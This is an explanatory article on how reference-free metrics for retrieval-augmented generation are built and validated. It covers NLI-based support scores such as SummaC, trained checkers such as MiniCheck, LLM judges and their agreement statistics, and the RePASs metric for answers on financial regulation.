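# Reference-free metrics for retrieval-augmented generation: how they are built and what they measure

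## Background: scoring an answer without a reference answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component retrieves passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. A reference-free metric scores the answer without comparing it to a correct answer written by a person. It uses the answer, the retrieved passages and sometimes the question. Some of these metrics rely on a general-purpose classifier and others on a prompted language model. RePASs, a metric for answers about financial regulation, combines a trained extractor with two classifiers. Developers use the scores to choose between systems and to monitor systems already in service.

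Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk, and each incoming question, into a vector. A retriever picked the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's, and a language model called BART wrote the answer from the question and those chunks. They trained the retriever and BART together, but many later systems skip this step and paste the chunks into the prompt of an ordinary language model.

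Suppose a compliance officer asks how long a firm must keep the record of a client's complaint. The system retrieves two passages from a rulebook (invented for this example), "A firm must keep a record of each complaint for six years from the date it received the complaint" and "A firm must acknowledge a complaint in writing within five business days." The model answers, "Six years, starting on the day the complaint arrived." The second passage is about complaints but doesn't help answer the question. This is normal, because retrieval returns passages that look related to the question.

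### Scores with and without a reference

Lewis and colleagues scored their system against reference answers. They counted exact matches for short answers and used BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of shared wording, for longer ones. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes ROUGE-n as an F1 score on the n-grams (runs of n words) that a text shares with a human-written reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the text's n-grams that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's n-grams that appear in the text.

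The complaint example shows the weakness. Suppose the reference is "six years from receipt of the complaint". The wrong answer "two years from receipt of the complaint" shares six of its seven words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.86. The right answer "keep it seventy-two months after the client complains" shares only "the" and gets 0.13. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers have tested such measures, lists low scores for paraphrases among the main limits of overlap measures.

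Even a better method of comparison would need a reference answer, and Es, James and colleagues (2023) observe in *Ragas* that people building a RAG system usually have none. One reason is cost, which Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) also give in *Deepchecks*, where they present their evaluation product. In a field like financial regulation, an expert has to write the references, and each new document collection needs a new set. Another reason is that many questions have no single correct answer, as the textbook chapter on evaluation in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Some references also make sense only alongside the passages they came from. One dataset that Lewis and colleagues used includes the question "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", and no system can match the reference answer without seeing the passages its writer saw.

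A reference-free metric uses the retrieved passages, which every RAG system has, in place of a reference answer. A reference has about the same length and content as a good answer, so shared wording is at least a crude sign of quality. Passages are longer and much of their content is irrelevant, so the usual test is whether a sentence in the answer follows from them. Gerner and colleagues count this as one of three types of reference-free metric. Of the other two, one rates the answer's relevance and quality, and the other rates its safety and how well it follows instructions.

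### Natural language inference

The standard tool for that test is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives each of three labels a probability, with the three adding up to one. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the labels by truth values. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis could be either true or false.

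Much of the field's training data goes back to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Crowdworkers were shown the caption of a photograph and asked to write three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 labelled pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport". All five annotators marked it as entailment. The reversed pair is neutral, because men who are playing a sport may be playing tennis.

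In RAG, the passages normally serve as the premise and a sentence of the answer as the hypothesis. A specific text entails vaguer versions of itself, so an answer can become vaguer without losing any support. For example, the rule about six years entails both "the firm must keep the record for at least five years" and "firms have some duties concerning complaint records".

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences about a boat that sank, one placing the event in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict if they report the same sinking and are neutral if they report separate ones. The corpus mostly avoids this problem because both sentences in a pair refer to the same photograph, but sentences in a rulebook have no such shared reference. A passage that requires six years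 for complaints is compatible with an answer sentence that mentions five years for some other record, but a model trained on sentence pairs about a single scene may well label them contradictory.

Annotators also don't always agree on the labels. At least three of five agreed on 98% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, but all five agreed on only 58%.

### Five questions about an answer

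A person reading the compliance officer's answer could ask five things: whether the passages support it, whether it is correct, whether it addresses the question, whether it is complete, and whether it is useful. An answer can pass any one of the first four tests and fail another. Most problems with reference-free scores come from treating a result on one test as a result on the others.

Support, also called faithfulness or groundedness, concerns only the relation between the answer and the passages. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of commercial legal research tools, notes that in computer science groundedness means adherence to the supplied documents, whether or not they are relevant or accurate. Lawyers need them to be both, so the assessment classes an answer as "misgrounded" if it faithfully reports a retrieved ruling from the wrong jurisdiction.

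A system can give many more supported answers than correct ones. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to back each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as supported and plausible. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative. An answer can also be correct without support from the retrieved passages. When none of the passages retrieved for a question in one dataset contained the answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, using what the language model had learned in training.

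An answer can also be supported by its source without addressing the question. GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, and it answered that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quotation contained exactly that claim, so raters marked the answer as supported, but not as a plausible reply.

Scoring completeness requires a list of what a full answer contains. For a benchmark of questions about images, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) had people write down the essential facts for each question, then scored answers separately on covering those facts and on avoiding contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on coverage (67.7% to 59.9%) but lower on avoiding contradictions (58.8% to 64.7%).

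An answer is useful if the person who asked would find that it meets their need. This depends on the person as well as the text. Four pages listing every rule on complaints may be complete but of little help to an officer who wants one number. Cheng and colleagues give a clearer example of failure, in which a user supplies a company's annual financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This vague answer passes an entailment check because the report supports every word, but the user learns nothing from it. Cheng and colleagues warn that a system can reach a high factuality score with such short, evasive responses. They therefore add a second check, in which language models decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. Any response that fails counts as inaccurate,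 however well grounded it is.

### What it means to validate a metric

To validate a metric is to show that its scores agree with human judgements of the same answers. Agreement can mean two things. Suppose $m$ systems each answer $n$ questions, people rate all the answers, and the metric scores them too. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables of scores, with a row for each question and a column for each system, and let $C$ be some correlation function. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the two calculations:

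$$r_{\text{sample}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

The sample-level figure compares the systems' answers within each question and averages the results over questions. The system-level figure first averages each system's scores over all questions and then compares the averages, so errors on single answers can cancel out. A metric may therefore rank systems well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single answer. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Novikova and others, which found that metrics did better at the system level than at the sentence level.

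Three statistics recur in this literature.

- Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1.
- Kendall's tau is the share of pairs (usually pairs of systems) that metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance.

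Pearson correlation and Kendall's tau can differ widely on the same data. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) compares BLEU with human ratings of 11 German-to-English translation systems and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.92 but a tau of 0.56. A tau of 0.56 means that BLEU put 12 of the 55 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers, as *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) notes, so one very bad system can raise it.

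Correlation also misses a consistent gap between two sets of scores, which kappa detects. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate answers) that scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45. When they tested 54 real judges on answers from RAG systems, with reference answers supplied, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80. Only 27 of those also agreed with the human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

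An LLM judge can also agree only weakly with people on single contests and still rank systems much as they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges decide 4,000 contests between pairs of responses that users of the website Chatbot Arena had already voted on. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the individual votes, but its ranking of the nine systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, with two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna did poorly on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, or 15 pairs in the wrong order. Each contest had only one human vote, so part of the low kappa is probably noise among the voters.

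Tau also depends on which systems are ranked. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) observes that a high correlation is easier to reach when the systems are many and varied, even for a judge that cannot separate the best few. A developer choosing between two versions of one system needs a judge that can make these finer distinctions.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on who the humans are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries rated by two panels. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. To interpret a validation figure, readers need to know who rated the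 answers and which of the five questions the raters had in mind.

Developers sometimes offer weaker evidence, that good answers get a high average score. A metric that gave every answer full marks would pass that test. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 252 were grounded in their documents and 68 were not. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the benchmark's original prompt had the highest accuracy of any combination they tried, at 80.9%, but passing every response would have scored 78.8%. Its published rates imply that it passed 249 of the grounded responses and 58 of the ungrounded ones. GPT-5 with a revised prompt was less accurate, at 71.6%, and wrongly failed 69 grounded responses, but it correctly failed 46 of the ungrounded ones. Cheng and colleagues chose it as one of their two judges, using a measure that gives the two classes equal weight.

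## SummaC and its successors: from sentence-pair inference to a support score

The usual way of turning NLI probabilities into a support score comes from research on summaries. A summary should contain only what its source article supports, so checking one is like checking a RAG answer against its retrieved passages. Early attempts to check summaries with NLI models failed. In one, researchers used an NLI model to choose among candidate summaries and ended up with more factual errors. In another, an NLI model separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributed these failures to the length of the input, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and earlier researchers had given them whole documents.

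### Fill a matrix, take the maximum, average

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair, with the source sentence as premise and the summary sentence as hypothesis. The entailment probabilities fill a matrix with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. Laban and colleagues give this example, with four source sentences and three summary sentences:

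| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The next step keeps only the largest number in each column, which is the strongest support that any one source sentence gives to that summary sentence. The three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their average, 0.67, is the score. For $M$ source sentences and $N$ summary sentences, with $E_{ij}$ as the number in row $i$ and column $j$:

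$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}$$

The low third number correctly points to the summary's one unsupported sentence. When Laban and colleagues gave an NLI model the same article and summary without splitting either one, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

This version is called SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot") because it needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. Its weakness is that the maximum depends on a single score, which may be wrong. If an NLI model wrongly classifies one unrelated pair in a hundred as entailment, and these errors are independent, an unsupported sentence compared with 50 source sentences has about a 40% chance of at least one false match. That chance grows with every extra passage a RAG system retrieves. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution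 of scores in a column.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of summaries that people had checked for consistency with the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that a method passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it catches. Random guessing would score about 50%. An NLI model applied to whole documents reached 61.3%, SummaC-ZS 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, reached 69.4%. It generates questions from each text and checks whether the other text gives the same answers, which made it about 19 times slower than SummaC.

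How much the short inputs helped depended on the NLI model. With a model trained only on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres, SummaC-ZS scored 56.4% on undivided texts and 70.3% on single sentences. With a model also trained on the newer VitaminC dataset, both settings scored 72.1%. The best setting for that model compared each summary sentence with the whole article and scored 73.1%, so splitting the source mostly made up for a weakness in some NLI models.

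SummaC-Conv did about as well with entailment probabilities alone (74.4%) as with entailment and contradiction probabilities together (74.0%). With contradiction probabilities alone, it scored 72.5%. With two other NLI models, adding contradiction probabilities improved the score by at most one point. RePASs, the regulatory metric, nevertheless scores contradiction separately.

### Sentences that combine two sources

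The method fails when one output sentence combines information from two source sentences. Given the two invented rules about complaints, a model might answer, "A firm must acknowledge a complaint within five business days and keep a record of it for six years." Each rule entails only half of this sentence, so an accurate NLI model would label both pairs neutral. The column might contain 0.10 and 0.08, so the sentence would score 0.10 even though the two rules together fully support it. The same content written as two sentences would score close to 1.

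Laban and colleagues call this sentence fusion. Splitting the source into two-sentence blocks raised SummaC-Conv from 74.4% to 74.7%, but such blocks help only if the two facts are in adjacent sentences. In RAG, a question that needs several passages calls for a combined answer, and the facts in it may come from different documents.

Averaging causes a different problem. One fabricated sentence in a ten-sentence answer lowers the score by at most 0.1, even if the reader will act on that sentence. Padding can also raise the score. If the summary in the example had a fourth sentence copied from the article, with an entailment probability of 1, its score would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, although the false sentence would still be there.

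### Errors inside the NLI model

The numbers in the matrix can be wrong because NLI models make systematic errors, some of which come from how people wrote the training data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple text classifier that predicted the label well from the hypothesis alone, because crowdworkers tended to write each type of hypothesis in similar ways. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the entailed hypothesis dropped detail ("at least three people"), the neutral one added a purpose (to provide for her family), and the contradiction contained the word "not". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) also tests classifiers that ignore the premise, and argues that real inference should depend on both texts.

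Cues like these could distort a support score. Rulebooks contain many prohibitions, and a model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction may reject a correct sentence about what a firm must not do. A vague answer resembles the entailed captions in the training data, which adds to the advantage it already has because a sentence that claims less is easier to entail.

Models also rely on shared words. "The firm must notify the client" and "The client must notify the firm" contain the same words but impose different duties. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Models of the time did poorly on it because they tended to take the overlap as a sign of entailment. An earlier test added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label.

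### Judging without the question

A standard NLI model labels a pair of texts without taking a question as input. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right label can depend on the question. For example, "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park", but the two sentences agree if the question is where Jack is.

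They built a benchmark of 21,655 examples by converting four existing datasets with GPT-4o. In one of the four, the premise is a Wikipedia biography and the hypothesis is a biography of the same person written by a language model. The two biographies of the actor Lanny Flaherty agree on his profession but disagree on his date of birth, so a single label for the pair would give little information. Each pair of biographies has 28 questions on average.

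Canby and colleagues then prompted five language models from the GPT and Gemini families to classify the examples with and without the question, after showing them a few solved cases. On the biographies, average balanced accuracy was 79.8% with the question and 59.5% without it. The gap was 15 points on texts derived from image captions and 7 points on pairs of documents answering a yes-or-no question. It was smallest on answers from RAG systems, where accuracy was 72.6% with the question and 67.8% without it. Canby and colleagues explain that these answers were written in response to the question, so most of their content is already relevant. The labels are imperfect, since human checkers agreed with only 76% to 94% of them, depending on the dataset.

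So for RAG, the question seems to matter less for the support label than the Jack example suggests. But a short answer may not make sense without it. "Six years, starting on the day the complaint arrived" is not a complete statement, and an NLI model cannot identify what lasts six years without the question. SummaC's formula also does not measure whether a supported sentence answers the question.

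### Copying, length and fluency

A metric can agree with human ratings because it tracks a simpler property that happens to correlate with quality in the test data. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, looked for such properties in metrics for summaries and dialogue. For summaries, they chose two trained entailment models: FactCC, which compares a summary with the whole article, and DAE, which checks entailment for individual grammatical links between words. They compared both with density, the average length of the segments that a summary copies from the article.

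The data were human ratings of faithfulness for 16 summarisation systems. DAE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density. FactCC's correlations were 0.36 and 0.59. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC did.

This doesn't by itself show that the metrics are wrong, because an article supports the sentences copied from it and a sound support metric should score them highly. The problem appears among systems that rarely copy. Durmus and colleagues selected the systems with a human rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30, a group that included the best systems of the time. They then counted how often each metric ranked a pair of systems in the same order as the human ratings.

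| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Within this group, the first three metrics scored below the 50% expected by chance. The human ratings there all lie within half a point of one another, which makes the correct order hard to establish, but the metric in the last row did better on the same pairs. Durmus and colleagues trained that metric on FactCC's data with an added component that predicted density from the network's internal representation, and they adjusted the network to make that prediction fail. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28.

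The test closest to RAG used chatbot replies written from a Wikipedia passage. People had labeled each reply as entailed by the passage or not. An entailment metric built for this task had a correlation of 0.37 with the human labels and 0.51 with density. Density and the share of the reply's words that appear in the passage both predicted the labels better than the metric did.

In ordinary conversation, which has no source text, the simple properties were length and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Neither takes into account what the other speaker said. On one of three datasets, the two combined predicted human quality ratings better than any of the trained metrics. On another, the best trained metric had a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings and 0.51 with length.

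### The metric as a model of the answer

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make an argument that applies to every reference-free metric. A text generator can be described as a function $\theta(x, y)$ that scores each possible output $y$ for an input $x$, together with a search for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric $\mathcal{M}(x, y)$ also scores an output from the input alone. It is therefore a generator too, and its own best output is

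$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; \mathcal{M}(x, y)$$

A developer can run this search while the system is in use, because it requires only what the system already has. A reference-based metric doesn't allow this, because the system has no access to the reference.

Deutsch and colleagues carried out the search for three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so they had that model translate the text. For COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings of translations, they generated many candidate translations and kept the one with the highest score. For QuestEval, they built a summary by repeatedly adding whichever article sentence raised the score most. In every dataset, the outputs they found outscored all the submitted systems. For German to English, the best submitted system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, while the search reached 0.478.

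Measured against human references, the texts were often average or worse, and on one dataset the summaries optimised for QuestEval ranked among the lowest. In one German sentence, a man isn't ill but has a bad *Kater*, which can mean either "hangover" or "cat". Prism-src scored a translation in which he has "one powerful cat" higher (−0.4) than the human translation, which gives him a hangover (−1.6).

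The metrics also gave higher scores to systems whose outputs were more similar to the metrics' own best outputs. Deutsch and colleagues treated each metric's best output as a reference and measured how similar the other systems' outputs were to it. Across systems, the average correlation between this similarity and the metric's ordinary scores was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. A system that improves on the metric's own best output will therefore tend to score lower because its output is different.

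Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they used reference-based metrics instead of human ratings to judge the optimised texts. They also accept that a reference has no obvious use in judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. They advise reporting reference-free scores as diagnostics and not treating a higher score as progress.

This advice matters for support scores such as SummaC-ZS. Any sentence copied from the source scores close to 1, even if it is irrelevant to the question, so no search is needed to find the best output. Under Prism-src, the best output is at least an attempt at a translation. In the RIRAG-2025 competition on regulatory questions, which scored answers with RePASs, copied passages outscored answers written by experts.

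### Checkers trained for support

Later metrics still check whether the source supports a claim, yes or no, but they replace the general NLI model with one trained for that task. *MiniCheck* (2024), which Laban co-wrote, introduced the best known of these models. It takes a whole document as the premise and labels a claim supported or unsupported, with no separate label for contradiction.

Its training data deals directly with sentence fusion. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into small facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together, then turns all the sentences into a document. For example, the fact "the firm may delete the record in March 2026" could depend on one sentence giving the six-year rule and another dating the complaint to March 2020. Leaving out either sentence produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. A second procedure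 starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time, and records which claims lose their support. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI dataset.

The MiniCheck paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people had marked claims, mostly written by language models, as supported or unsupported by a document. A model's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets. The largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. SummaC-ZS scored 67.9%, while SummaC-Conv, which had beaten it on the SummaC benchmark, scored 62.1%. One likely reason is that Laban and colleagues had tuned the cut-off between consistent and inconsistent for each dataset, while the main comparison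 on LLM-AggreFact used a single fixed rule.

The researchers also tested two common additions. One splits each claim into small facts and checks them separately. This took two to four times as much computation, changed GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. The other rewrites each claim so that it makes sense out of context, which would turn "six years" into a full statement about complaint records. This changed 57% of the claims in one set of long answers, but it did not change GPT-4's average and slightly lowered MiniCheck's. The researchers suspect that models infer the missing context well when the document is already on the right topic, but they still expect rewriting to help at the retrieval stage of RAG.

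MiniCheck only partly removes the fusion problem. If a claim comes with several documents, the standard procedure checks it against each one and takes the maximum score, as SummaC does with sentences. A claim that needs two documents therefore still fails, unless the developer joins them into one text. LLM-AggreFact contains few tests of this, because its claims don't require evidence from widely separated places.

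Developers now use MiniCheck to score RAG systems. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, applies it to each claim in an answer and reports the fraction supported, averaged over answers. The developers first tested MiniCheck on 120 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs in which people marked the unsupported parts. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for RAGTruth's other two tasks, so they consider it validated only for question answering.

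### Trained checkers and LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset and ranked a larger MiniCheck model first, ahead of much bigger language models. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports the model's score as 77.4%.

Work in 2025 showed that LLM judges could be improved without retraining. *Verifying the Verifiers* compares a MiniCheck model with 12 language models on examples from 14 benchmarks, and reports that adding a few solved examples to the prompt significantly improved the language models. The company Vectara used a similar idea in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Its judge, FaithJudge, receives unsupported statements that people have already marked. Vectara introduced it because of the limits of existing detectors, including its own.

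By November 2026 the top five places on the leaderboard belonged to "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The best, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system they sell, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. Their 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the leading systems means little. They also ran each component alone. On a sample of 2,992 claims the overall scores were close, but the errors were not:

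| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Frontier language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore (all three) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found the same pattern when they compared the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. But Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, a statistically significant difference that makes Jev clearly the weaker filter for unsupported claims.

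The difference matters even more when a developer reports the share of supported claims as a metric. On these 495 claims, Jev labelled 58.4% supported and Astra 49.7%, while the human figure was 60.0%. A RAG system's support score could therefore change by almost nine points because its developer changed the checker. Astra caught more of the unsupported claims, but its figure was further from the human one because it also rejected many supported claims.

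ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions written by experts, remains difficult. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Scores barely changed even though models improved over those two years, so the labels may be part of the problem.

Checking one sentence at a time also still helps in some cases. One dataset in LLM-AggreFact treats a summary of several sentences as a single claim. GauntletScore caught 33 of the dataset's 57 unsupported summaries, while decision model A, which checks each summary as a whole, caught 21. GauntletScore was right and the decision model wrong on 15 summaries, eight of them because GauntletScore checked the sentences separately.

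Paraphrase may also still be a weakness. The decision models passed more than 97% of the supported summaries in that dataset. In another, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily, they passed 77% and 85%, and GauntletScore passed 65%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is in the direction expected from Durmus and colleagues' results. An answer that explains a rule in plain words may still be more likely to fail a support check than one that repeats the rule's wording.

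## RePASs: a regulatory metric built from an obligation extractor and two NLI models

RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score) adds a test of completeness to a support score. SummaC can't detect omissions, so an answer that copies one rule and ignores four others still gets close to full marks. In compliance work, a missing duty can be as harmful as an invented one. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, therefore built RePASs around three requirements. Each answer sentence must have support from some passage sentence, no passage sentence may contradict it, and the answer must include every obligation in the passages.

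### The rulebooks and the questions

Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) is an international financial centre with its own regulator. Its rules fill 40 documents of 30 to 100 pages each, about 640,000 words in total. A firm might ask what it must do when it suspects a client of laundering money, and the relevant duties may be spread over several rulebooks. Gokhan and colleagues set a two-stage task in which a system retrieves the passages that contain the relevant obligations, then writes one answer that combines them.

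Gokhan and colleagues' dataset, ObliQA, holds 27,869 questions, each paired with the passages that should answer it. To produce the simpler questions, they gave GPT-4 a single passage and told it to write a realistic question that the passage implicitly answers. For the broader ones, they grouped the rules under 69 topics, gave GPT-4 several rules at a time, and told it to write what a compliance officer would ask the regulator. About three quarters of the questions have one passage, and the rest have two to six.

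They then filtered the pairs with a small NLI model, nli-deberta-v3-xsmall, using the passage as premise and the question as hypothesis. They kept pairs labelled as entailment, dropped those labelled as contradiction, and kept neutral pairs only if entailment was more probable than contradiction. This is an odd use of NLI, since a question is neither true nor false. The same model produces two of the three parts of RePASs, so its errors can affect both the choice of passages and the scoring of answers.

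ADGM experts checked 991 of the questions and accepted nearly all of them as realistic. Of the 1,847 passages that came with these questions, they marked 87% as relevant, 9% as relevant but not a direct answer, and almost 4% as irrelevant.

ObliQA's published training and test sets share source documents, so a retriever trained on one question from a document may already have seen the passage that answers a test question. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the sets so that each document appears in only one of them. The rebuilt sets have 989 fewer question-passage pairs, and results on them are not directly comparable with those on the original sets.

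### Three scores and a composite

RePASs starts by splitting the passages and the answer into sentences. The small NLI model compares every passage sentence $p_j$, as premise, with every answer sentence $a_i$, as hypothesis. It gives each pair a probability of entailment, $\mathrm{ent}(p_j, a_i)$, and one of contradiction, $\mathrm{con}(p_j, a_i)$. For each answer sentence, the metric keeps the highest of each, $e_i$ and $c_i$. Averaging each over the $N$ answer sentences gives the entailment score $E_s$ and the contradiction score $C_s$:

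$$E_s = \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_N}{N}, \quad e_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{ent}(p_j, a_i) \qquad\qquad C_s = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \quad c_i = \max_j\,\mathrm{con}(p_j, a_i)$$

$E_s$ is the SummaC-ZS formula with a different NLI model, so it has the same problem with sentences that combine two rules. The highest entailment and contradiction probabilities for an answer sentence can come from different passage sentences, so a sentence copied from one rule can get an entailment probability of 0.99 from that rule and a contradiction probability of 0.99 from another.

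The third part, obligation coverage, needs a list of duties. A trained classifier, the obligation extractor, marks the $M$ passage sentences that state one. A larger NLI model, deberta-large-mnli, then compares each marked sentence $o_k$ with each answer sentence $a_l$. If the highest entailment probability for an obligation, $g_k$, is above 0.7, the obligation counts as covered. The coverage score $OC_s$ is the share of obligations that pass:

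$$OC_s = \frac{\text{number of obligations with } g_k > 0.7}{M}, \qquad g_k = \max_l\,\mathrm{ent}(o_k, a_l)$$

The threshold makes $OC_s$ less smooth than the other two scores. If the passages contain only two obligations and one probability rises from 0.69 to 0.71, $OC_s$ jumps by 0.5.

The composite adds support and coverage and subtracts contradiction:

$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E_s - C_s + OC_s + 1}{3}$$

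Before the last two steps, the result lies between −1 and 2. Adding one and dividing by three rescales it to between 0 and 1.

### The obligation extractor

Gokhan and colleagues trained the extractor on labels from GPT-4 rather than from lawyers. They prompted GPT-4, without any solved examples, to pull sentences out of regulatory documents and label each one as an obligation or not. They then fine-tuned LegalBERT, a small language model pre-trained on legal text, to reproduce those labels.

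On Hugging Face, yashmalviya's *legal-bert-base-uncased-regnlp-obligation-classifier* page reports 99.6% accuracy for a copy of the obligation classifier that a competition team retrained. The copy found 99.3% of the obligations and had no false positives. These figures are consistent with an evaluation set of 460 sentences in which it missed two of 278 obligations, and the training log implies a training set of about 1,840 sentences. The page credits the data to the ObliQA researchers, so the labels are presumably GPT-4's. If so, the 99.6% measures agreement with GPT-4, and a lawyer might label some sentences differently.

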